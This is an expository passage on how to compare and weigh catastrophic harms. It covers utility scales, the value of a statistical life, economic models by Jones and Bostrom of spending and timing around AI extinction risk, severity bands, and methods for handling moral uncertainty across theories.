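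She can place other harms on the scale in the same way. Suppose she thinks that a pandemic killing a hundred million people is as bad as a one-in-2,000 chance of extinction, and that the permanent loss of self-government in a large country is as bad as a one-in-10,000 chance. These harms score 0.0005 and 0.0001, which gives an exchange rate of 5. Although the two harms share no natural unit, the pandemic is five times as bad in the sense that she equates it with five times the chance of extinction. A 1% chance of the pandemic then has an expected severity of 0.000005, and a 3% chance of losing self-government has an expected severity of 0.000003, so the pandemic is the greater risk for her.

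We can also check her answers against each other, which Keynes's direct judgement hardly allowed. The pandemic scores 500 times as much as the loss of 100,000 lives, so she should find a one-in-500 chance of the pandemic as bad as losing those lives for certain. If she says one in 1,000 instead, because the pandemic kills a thousand times as many people, her answers conflict and she has to revise at least one. Intermediate questions are useful because few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, although it changes the score tenfold. One in 500 and one in 2,000 are easier to think about, and multiplying them gives one in a million, though the errors in the two answers multiply too.

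The method fails if she gives either of two answers. She may say, "I cannot name a q." Perhaps she is sure that a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction is worse than losing 100,000 lives and that a one-in-a-trillion chance is not as bad. But she has no view about any chance between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million. Her preferences are then incomplete, and the loss has a range of possible scores, the highest 10,000 times the lowest, rather than a single score. If an interviewer insists on a number, she will probably give one, but she may have made it up on the spot.

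She may instead say that no q is small enough, which violates continuity. If every chance of extinction is worse than the certain loss of 100,000 lives, that loss must score less than every positive number. It must also score more than 0, because it is worse than no harm, and no real number meets both conditions. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may give either of these answers.

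### Whether utility measures how bad a harm is

If she names one in a million, it doesn't follow that she considers extinction a million times as bad as the loss of 100,000 lives. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes in *Lessons from economics*. Arrow wrote that we could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square and describe the person as maximising the expected value of the new scale's square root.

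We can rescale severities in the same way. If we take the square root of every score, the loss of 100,000 lives goes from 0.000001 to 0.001, and we can describe her as minimising the expected square of the new scores. Her choices stay the same, but extinction is now only a thousand times as bad as losing 100,000 lives. On this description, she will tolerate only a tiny chance of extinction partly because she strongly dislikes risking very large harms. We can't tell from her choices between gambles which description is correct.

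Broome calls the assumption that utility measures how good things are for a person "Bernoulli's Hypothesis", because Daniel Bernoulli seems to have made it in 1738. It implies that risk to a person's good is never bad in itself. For example, if the goodness of a person's day equals the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy, one certain hour is no better for her than an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this implausible. He thinks economists accepted the hypothesis because they used the word "utility" both for a person's good and for a number that represents her preferences.

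His main example is the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that overall value is a sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold. What is better for each person must satisfy the axioms, what is better overall must satisfy them too, and an option must be better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Harsanyi took this result to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilitarianism follows only if utility is wellbeing.

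If utility is, for example, the square root of wellbeing, two people with wellbeing of 1 and 9 have a total utility of 1 + 3 = 4, while two people with 5 each have about 4.47. The equal distribution is better, although total wellbeing is 10 in both cases. The same square root makes a guaranteed wellbeing of 5 better for one person than an even chance of 1 or 9. Harsanyi's theorem therefore ties the badness of inequality to the badness of risk. If utility equals wellbeing, neither is bad in itself.

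Harsanyi replied that if we use utilities to represent people's interests in every social decision, refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends him by comparing wellbeing to the size of a box. If one cubic package is "twice as big" as another, we can't tell whether it needs a doorway twice as wide until someone says whether "big" refers to the side, the face or the volume. She argues that before decision theory, the claim that one gain in wellbeing is twice as large as another probably had a similarly unsettled meaning, and that Harsanyi chose one way to settle it. There are few alternatives. We could count the distinct states of happiness between two lives, for example, but we have no reason to expect this count to match how much the difference between them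 matters, whereas preferences between gambles have at least some connection to how much it matters.

Broome defends Harsanyi with a different argument. The utilities that determine how a person's possible gains and losses weigh against each other also determine, by the theorem, how one person's gains weigh against another's. Broome thinks this makes them a good candidate for the quantity of wellbeing, although he doesn't think we are forced to accept it. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen overlooked, but he still finds their reply insufficient. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) try to defend the utilitarian interpretation by starting from a ranking of risk-free options and extending it to lotteries. Greaves had objected that an unpublished version of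 this approach presupposes a precise notion of wellbeing independent of gambles, which she doubts we have.

Greaves writes about the wellbeing of individuals, but her view also suits catastrophic harms if whoever publishes a figure explains what it means. "The pandemic is five times as bad as losing self-government" would mean that the person whose choices set the scale is indifferent between some chance of the pandemic and five times that chance of losing self-government. Anyone can test this claim by asking that person. The further claim that the harm itself is five times as great requires an argument that risk is not bad in itself, which the person's choices can't provide.

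### Whose preferences to use

All these numbers describe one person, and a public risk estimate has to settle whose numbers to use. It could average many people's scores, but the result depends on which harm's score is held fixed. Suppose our first person says that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad as losing 100,000 lives, and a second says one in 80,000. If we fix extinction at 1, their scores for the loss are 0.000001 and 0.0000125. The average is 0.00000675, which makes extinction about 148,000 times as bad as the loss. If we instead fix the loss at 1, their scores for extinction are 1,000,000 and 80,000, and the average is 540,000. The same answers therefore give two exchange rates that differ by a factor of more than three.

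Utilities derived from each person's own preferences have no common unit. Greaves accepts this as a sound criticism of Harsanyi, whose theorem supports at most a weighted sum of people's wellbeing. Whoever combines people's answers has to choose the weights. Fixing extinction at 1 for everyone is one such choice, because it assumes that extinction is equally bad according to each person's preferences.

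People also disagree about facts, and unanimous support for a decision can hide that disagreement. Suppose two residents each expect a benefit of 1 from a new dam. One thinks failure has a 0.1% chance and a harm of 500, and the other thinks it has a 10% chance and a harm of 5. Each expects a harm of 0.5, so both support the dam. If we average their probabilities and their severities, the chance of failure is 5.05%, the harm is 252.5, and the expected harm is almost 13. The economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their beliefs don't deserve the same deference. On their view, an agency could reasonably take severities from the public and probabilities from engineers.

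Even an agency with agreed facts and weights might reject the axioms for public decisions. Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that social choices need not satisfy them. Suppose one of two similar towns has to accept a hazardous waste site, which would be equally bad in either. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin is as good as assigning the site to the first town. Many people would think the coin toss better because it gives both towns a fair chance. A defender of the axioms can count the unfairness as part of the outcome, but then the agency has to decide how bad unfairness is on the same scale as the deaths.

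Most of the people who would lose by extinction have not been born, so no one can survey them. An analyst can answer the standard gamble on their behalf, but the q she gives reflects her own preferences.

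## Converting harms into money, lives or severity levels

Government agencies usually convert harms into a unit they already use, such as dollars, deaths or years of life. They rarely ask people what chance of extinction would be as bad as losing 100,000 lives. Anyone can check the arithmetic of a conversion, but agencies still need a source for the exchange rate.

### The value of a statistical life

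Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to reduce their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the payment divided by the reduction in risk:

$1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10,000,000

Economists estimate such payments from surveys, or from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs. American agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. These figures summarise many small trades that people routinely make between money and risk, and don't measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

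We can also use the value of a life to put a price on a risk. At $10 million a life, a 1% risk of death is priced at 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). A 10% risk would be priced at $1 million, which most people could not pay. The multiplication assumes that each extra bit of safety is worth the same amount, but people who have spent most of their income on safety will value their remaining dollars more. The $10 million figure is therefore reliable only for small risks, and an analyst who applies it to a large one needs a model of how the price changes with the size of the risk.

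### How much to spend on preventing extinction

The economist Charles Jones built a model of this kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. Jones admits the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

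In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. She should increase her spending on safety until

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income she spends on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending almost 1.8% of GDP.

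The full model lets η change as spending rises. Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

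| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of what can be eliminated | 7.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of life, because the model multiplies the two. Counting future people changes the answer more than any other value input. Jones adds only one future generation, the same size as the present population, but values each life in it at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples the total value at stake.

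Under Jones's other baseline assumptions, the model's break-even value of a life is about $2.4 million, the point at which the best amount to spend falls to zero. This is well below the American figure, so within the baseline the case for spending something doesn't depend on the exact value used. It depends much more on how effective the spending is. Jones calculates that the best amount would also be zero if spending were only a fifth as effective.

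Jones also tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with the initial risk ranging from 0 to 2% and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the combinations and zero in 33%. These percentages partly reflect the ranges he chose, so they are not the probability that spending is worthwhile. According to Gilson (2026), Jones says he can't give the exact right number.

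Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, defend this general approach on political grounds. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on concern for very distant generations, because that concern would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem and still implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

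That is a strong argument for converting harms into money, but only when the harms are deaths. Jones's model has two outcomes, survival and extinction, so a permanent dictatorship under which everyone survived would count as a success.

### How much extinction risk to accept for growth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. He first considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. To compare the two, he puts a value on a year of life. An American with 40 years left and a life worth $10 million values each year at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000. The expected loss of life from another year of AI is therefore worth 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain in consumption,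 so the AI is worth running at first.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more consumption. They should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss is then 10% too. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. They should then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and every doubling of consumption halves the remaining distance to it. They should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 1.57 times as high, and accept about a 4% chance of extinction. Both values are common in economics.

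The answer is equally sensitive to the annual risk. At 2% a year instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, more than the 10% gain, so nobody should run the AI. Jones calls his two annual risks "completely made up".

In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He considers an AI that raises growth to 10%, one that also halves the death rate, and one that makes consumption infinite immediately.

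| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1%, while 10% growth with half the deaths justifies 29%. Jones says this is because lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction. We can compare deaths with deaths without deciding how much an extra dollar matters to someone who is already rich.

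Placing more weight on the future strengthens both effects. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and a much lower discount rate, the largest acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but rises to 91.2% if AI also halves mortality. An agency that published only one of these figures would hide a value judgement that changes the answer almost thirtyfold.

In Jones's model, the parameter γ describes both how little a rich person's wellbeing rises with extra consumption and how much she dislikes gambling with her consumption. Broome warned against confusing these two things.

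Jones also points out that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse.

### Counting years of life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures both the benefits and the harms of AI in years of life, which avoids pricing life in dollars. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers when to launch an AI far more capable than people. It counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

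If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1%. The extraordinary size of this figure comes from the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the cut-off at 33.3%.

It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many economists discount the future, counting each later year for slightly less. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years count as about 33, and the 40 years as about 18. Launching is then worthwhile only if the risk is below about 44%. Bostrom's formulas give the last three cut-offs in the table below.

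| Assumptions | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97.1% |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33.3% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 72% |
| The same, with extra years gradually worth less | 61% |

The discount rate makes a larger difference than any other value input in the table. The last row uses a mild version of diminishing value, which Bostrom takes from studies of how people value longer lives.

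In reality we could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Bostrom supposes that the risk at launch falls by a fixed percentage each year, and that people keep dying at the ordinary rate of about 2.5% a year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with a 3% discount rate. If it instead falls by only a thousandth each year, the best delay is zero without discounting and 142 years with a 3% discount rate. After 142 years, about 97% of the people whose interests the model counts would have died.

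Bostrom then separates the time needed to build such an AI from any pause between building it and using it widely. He assumes that researchers make the fastest progress on safety just after the system is built, because they can then study the system itself. Under this assumption, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a dangerous system usually fails. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and to wait after failures.

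An early launch benefits people who are old or seriously ill, who may not live to see a late one, more than healthy young people, who can wait for better odds. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier date.

A more serious problem is that an average number of years doesn't show who gets them. Bostrom says in a footnote that we could read the probability of extinction more generally as the expected fraction of people who die at launch. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of the population and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. That is more than 40, so the simple model would favour the launch, whereas d'Alembert's legislator hesitated to sacrifice one citizen in five.

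On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The objection is fair if someone quotes 97% as an acceptable risk. But Bostrom doesn't claim that it is, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves out future generations, and the moral theories that count them differ on how much they matter.

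### Severity bands for AI

An analyst may be able to defend a rough exchange rate but not a precise one. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight. An assessor lists the ways an AI system could harm society or the natural world, then traces each one from the system's abilities to the possible effects. She assigns each risk to broad bands of likelihood and severity, for example an order of magnitude wide, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The accompanying workbook combines the estimates for all the risks into a report card.

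If the bands' limits are actual quantities, an assessor can multiply them, though the result is imprecise. For example, multiplying a band of 1 million to 10 million deaths by a probability band of 1% to 10% gives between 10,000 and 1 million expected deaths.

Anyone who puts different kinds of harm in the same severity band also chooses an exchange rate between them. Suppose a band covers 1,000 to 10,000 deaths and $10 billion to $100 billion of economic damage. The middle of the band fits the usual value of a statistical life, since 3,000 deaths at $10 million each come to $30 billion. But 10,000 deaths also get the same severity as $10 billion of damage, which is $1 million a death, and 1,000 deaths get the same severity as $100 billion, which is $100 million a death. The implied exchange rate therefore varies by a factor of 100 within the band.

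That may be good enough for sorting deaths and property damage, but the loss of self-government is much harder to place in a band. An assessor who puts it in the same band as a million deaths has made a judgement at least as important as her estimate of its probability, and that judgement affects every total that includes this harm. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to document their assumptions, and this one deserves a separate entry.

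### The dispute over unequal values of life

The best-known public rejection of a conversion concerned climate change. In 1995 a team led by the economist David Pearce was writing a chapter on the social costs of warming for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. The studies the team reviewed valued a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and roughly $100,000 to $150,000 in the poorest, so their damage totals counted 10 to 15 deaths in the poorest countries the same as one death in a rich country.

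The studies followed the definition of the value of a statistical life. Suppose a person in a rich country would pay $150 to reduce her risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Someone who earns a tenth as much and would give up the same share of income would pay $15. Dividing each payment by the reduction in risk gives values of $1.5 million and $150,000. The second value is lower because that person has less money, not because she cares less about staying alive.

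Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, organised opposition to the figures, and India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, urged other governments to reject them. Pearce's team refused to change the chapter. But governments must approve the panel's summary for policymakers, and in the version they approved that autumn, they said there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

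The critics were right about the total. The $15 figure is some evidence of how a poor person weighs safety against food or rent, but adding it to a rich person's $150 assumes that a dollar matters equally to both, which is very implausible. It also matters who caused the harm. Asking people what they would pay to avoid a danger makes sense if they have to buy their own protection, but most of the emissions came from richer countries. Asking the potential victims what compensation they would accept would probably have produced much higher figures.

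Economists can correct the total by giving more weight to a poor person's dollars, but how much more depends on γ. If γ is 1, a dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, and $150,000 × 10 = $1.5 million, so both deaths count equally. If γ is 2, a dollar matters a hundred times as much to that person, and the poor person's death counts ten times as much as the rich person's. Someone who thinks all deaths are equally bad would do better to count deaths directly than to search for the value of γ that makes them count equally.

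### Whether people have stable exchange rates

Analysts who convert harms into money by surveying what people would pay assume that people already have an exchange rate between the two. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of Americans what their households would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in open oil ponds. They told one group that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents a bird in the first group and 0.044 cents in the third, so the exchange rate differed by a factor of about 90 depending on which group an analyst used. The answers probably measured how strongly people felt about drowning birds, which hardly depended on the number of birds.

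Surveys on mortality often find a similar insensitivity, even though people may have clearer views about their own safety than about birds. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham (2001) asked Americans what they would pay for a device that reduced their risk of dying in a car crash, and offered some of them twice as large a reduction as others. Without a visual aid, people offered the larger reduction said they would pay hardly any more. When the risk was drawn as an array of dots, they said they would pay nearly twice as much. Some of the instability therefore comes from confusion about small numbers, which a survey can reduce by explaining the risks better.

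Other people understand the numbers but object to trading lives for money. In experiments that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Others read that he had to choose which of two boys would get a liver. The experimenters varied which option he chose and how long he took to decide. Participants thought better of him if he took a long time to choose between the two boys, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between a boy and the money, even if he saved the boy.

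Tetlock calls exchanges like the second one taboo trade-offs. The experiment shows that many people condemn anyone who openly considers such trade-offs, but it doesn't show that these people have no exchange rate between money and lives. The hospital could presumably have used the $1 million to treat other patients, and a participant who was told those patients' names might have judged the administrator very differently. So when an agency asks the public for the price of a life, the answers may depend on how it phrased the question.

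The best evidence in favour of shared exchange rates comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. To combine conditions as different as blindness and back pain in one total, the researchers give each a disability weight between 0, for perfect health, and 1, for a state as bad as death. For the 2010 edition, Joshua Salomon and colleagues interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people answered online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different conditions and said which was healthier. The study covered 220 health states, and the final weights ranged from less than 0.01 for mild anaemia to 0.76 for acute schizophrenia.

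Answers from very different countries agreed closely. The correlation between each survey's results and the pooled results was at least 0.9, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. This agreement counts against the view that comparisons between unlike harms are always arbitrary or local.

A high correlation does not show that people agree on how bad the conditions are relative to death. If people in one country thought every condition was twice as bad relative to death as people elsewhere did, the correlation would be unaffected. From the comparisons of two people, the researchers could infer the order of the conditions and, from how often respondents disagreed, roughly how far apart they are. To place the conditions on a scale from perfect health to death, they also had to ask which of two health programmes does more good, and they asked this only in the online survey. Respondents were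 also judging only health. Their agreement that schizophrenia is worse than anaemia gives little reason to expect agreement on how many deaths are as bad as the loss of self-government.

### Whether every decision implies a price

Defenders of conversion reply that a decision can imply a price even if no one states it. If a government rejects a $200 million barrier that would save ten lives, it has in effect decided that each life is worth less than $20 million. They argue that it would be better to choose the figure openly and apply it consistently.

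The case for consistency is strong. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared more than 500 ways of saving lives in the United States. The median medical treatment cost $19,000 per year of life saved, while the median measure for controlling toxic substances cost $2.8 million. Moving money from the most expensive measures to the cheapest would save many more people for the same total cost.

But an agency with a fixed budget can make this improvement without putting a price on life. It only has to rank its options by the years of life each saves per dollar and start with the best. It needs a price to decide how large the budget should be, or to compare saving lives with some other kind of good.

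The different costs also count against the claim that decisions reveal a price. If the same government pays $2.8 million for a year of life in one programme and refuses to pay $50,000 in another, no single figure fits both choices. Even consistent choices only set a limit on the price. Rejecting the barrier implies that the government values a life at less than $20 million, which could mean $19 million or $1 million. That inference also assumes cost was the government's only reason, but it may have rejected the barrier because building it would have destroyed a village.

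We can apply the same inference to self-government. Suppose a country goes to war expecting 100,000 deaths, because fighting will raise its chance of remaining self-governing from 20% to 70%. If these were its only considerations, it judged the loss of self-government to be at least as bad as 100,000 ÷ 0.5 = 200,000 deaths. But a 3% chance of that loss is worse than a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a hundred million people only if the loss is worse than about 33 million deaths. We can't tell whether it is from the decision to fight, which gives only the minimum of 200,000.

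## Weighing extinction when moral theories disagree about its badness

Two people can agree on every fact about human extinction and still disagree about how bad it would be. Suppose both accept that it would kill eight billion people and prevent another 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) from living. One thinks that only the deaths matter, while the other thinks that each lost future life matters as much as each death. The second person's estimate of the harm is more than a million times the first's, and further research into the causes of extinction would not narrow the gap.

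### What extinction would take away

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years. In 2013, Bostrom estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live in that time, assuming a population of one billion and lifespans of a century. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used 10²⁴ as their main estimate of the expected number of future lives, because civilisation might spread beyond Earth.

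| Lives counted | Number | Multiple of the present population |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 1.25 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10²⁴ | 125 trillion |

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes several answers to the moral question of whether future lives count. The total view adds up the wellbeing in all lives, including future ones. On person-affecting views, creating a new person is neither good nor bad, so the harm of extinction is roughly the deaths of the eight billion people alive now. On the average view, only average wellbeing matters, so the number of future people makes little difference.

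A critical-level view counts a new life as good only if its wellbeing is above some critical level. Suppose each future life has a wellbeing of 50, where 0 is neutral for the person living it. If the critical level is 45, each life counts as 5, and the future is worth a tenth of its value on the total view. If the critical level is 60, each life counts as −10, and preventing these lives would be a benefit.

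Some losses can't be counted in lives. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that people alive today may owe it to earlier generations to protect and pass on what they inherited, including culture. Someone who agrees may have no idea how many deaths would be as bad as breaking that duty.

Even if we accept the total view, we may be unable to put a number on how bad extinction would be. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our evidence supports a probability distribution for the future's value that has no expected value. He illustrates the problem with the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, and we can make this series add up to any total by reordering its terms. If the future is like this, expected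 value theory can't rank any two options, so Wilkinson proposes an extension of it that can.

### Multiplying by confidence in each theory

MacAskill and colleagues treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. A person gives each moral theory a credence, which is how probable she thinks it is. Under each theory, every option has a score for its choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons to choose it. She calculates an option's expected choiceworthiness as she would its expected value, multiplying its score under each theory by her credence in that theory and adding the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total.

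If we simply follow whichever theory seems most likely, the result depends on how we count theories. In one of the book's examples, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Utilitarianism requires an option that all 98 versions forbid. Since utilitarianism is the single theory she finds most likely, she would have to choose that option while being 98% sure that it is wrong.

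Someone unsure which moral theory is true could choose the option most likely to be right, but this ignores how wrong each option might be. Suppose she is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the best choice, even though she is certain it is wrong.

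The multiplication is straightforward for theories that differ only in whose lives they count. For example, one form of utilitarianism counts only people who exist now, and another also counts future people. Both give the same value to saving someone alive today, so MacAskill and colleagues think we can use that value as a common unit. If extinction would kill eight billion people and prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, anyone whose credence in the second theory is above one in 1.25 million must then give the loss of those future lives more weight than the eight billion deaths.

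### When theories share no unit

Other theories are harder to compare. Suppose a drug would give two 16-year-olds nine more years of life each. A utilitarian who counts years values each person's gain at 9. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's total years values it at √25 − √16 = 1. If we treat these two values as equal, one prioritarian point equals nine utilitarian points. But if the two people are 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian point equals more than 16 utilitarian points. Both theories imply that giving the drug to both people is twice as good as giving it to one, but this agreement does not give us an exchange rate between the theories.

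An invented example shows how much can depend on that rate. A government can release, delay or halt a dangerous new technology. Under theory 1, which concerns the wellbeing of people now alive, these options score 10, 8 and 0. Under theory 2, which concerns a duty to keep humanity going, they score 0, 900 and 1,000. An official has a credence of 0.6 in theory 1 and 0.4 in theory 2.

If she multiplies the scores as they stand, release gets 0.6 × 10 = 6, delay gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 900 = 364.8, and halt gets 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, so halt wins. If she first rescales each theory so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, the totals are 0.6, 0.84 and 0.4, and delay wins. The result changes only because the units do, since her credences and each theory's evaluation of the options are the same in both calculations.

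If one point on theory 2 is worth k points on theory 1, the totals are 6 for release, 4.8 + 360k for delay and 400k for halt. Release has the highest total when k is below 1/300, delay when k is between 1/300 and 0.12, and halt when k is above 0.12. The first calculation used k = 1 and the second used k = 0.01, but neither value came from the theories.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Rescaling every theory to run from 0 to 1 is called range normalisation. The philosopher Ted Lockhart defended a rule of this kind in 2000 by comparing it to an election, in which every voter counts equally however strongly she feels. Andrew Sepielli objected that the rule is arbitrary, because we could just as well equalise the distance between each theory's best option and its average. MacAskill and colleagues accept that nobody can be unfair to a theory, but they think if no fact determines the unit,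 we need to choose it without favouring some theories over others.

On their view, range normalisation fails this test. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation treats a single lie as equal in badness to those ten billion lives of agony. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the second theory is only one in a hundred million.

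They prefer variance normalisation, which gives every theory's scores the same spread. We subtract the theory's average score from each of its scores and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically are from their average. The standard deviation is also a natural measure of a theory's influence. A theory that gives every option the same score can never affect a decision, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that. In the official's example, this method sets k at just under 0.01, so delay again ranks first.

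In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also favour variance normalisation, and speculate that governments could use such methods to combine incommensurable goods, such as human wellbeing and the environment. A government might do the same with deaths and the loss of self-government. It would be choosing to give the two equal influence, but it would still not know how bad one is compared with the other.

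Some theories only rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics is one of them. On this reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. For such theories they recommend the Borda rule, a voting method. An option's score on each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and we multiply these scores by the credences as before.

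The rule works well in their example of Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. The theory she finds most likely, at 35%, ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal last. The second, at 34%, ranks a retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last. The third, at 31%, ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction last. The Borda scores are −0.6 for conviction, 0.68 for a retrial and −0.08 for acquittal, so she should call for a retrial, which no theory ranks last.

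Applied to the official's example, the Borda rule recommends release.

| Method | Release | Delay | Halt | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as they stand | 6 | 364.8 | 400 | Halt |
| Range normalisation | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.4 | Delay |
| Variance normalisation | −0.01 | 0.51 | −0.51 | Delay |
| Borda rule | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Release |

The Borda rule scores delay halfway between the best and worst options, although delay is nearly as good as the best option under each theory. The rule should therefore be a last resort, for theories that rank options without specifying the size of the gaps between them.

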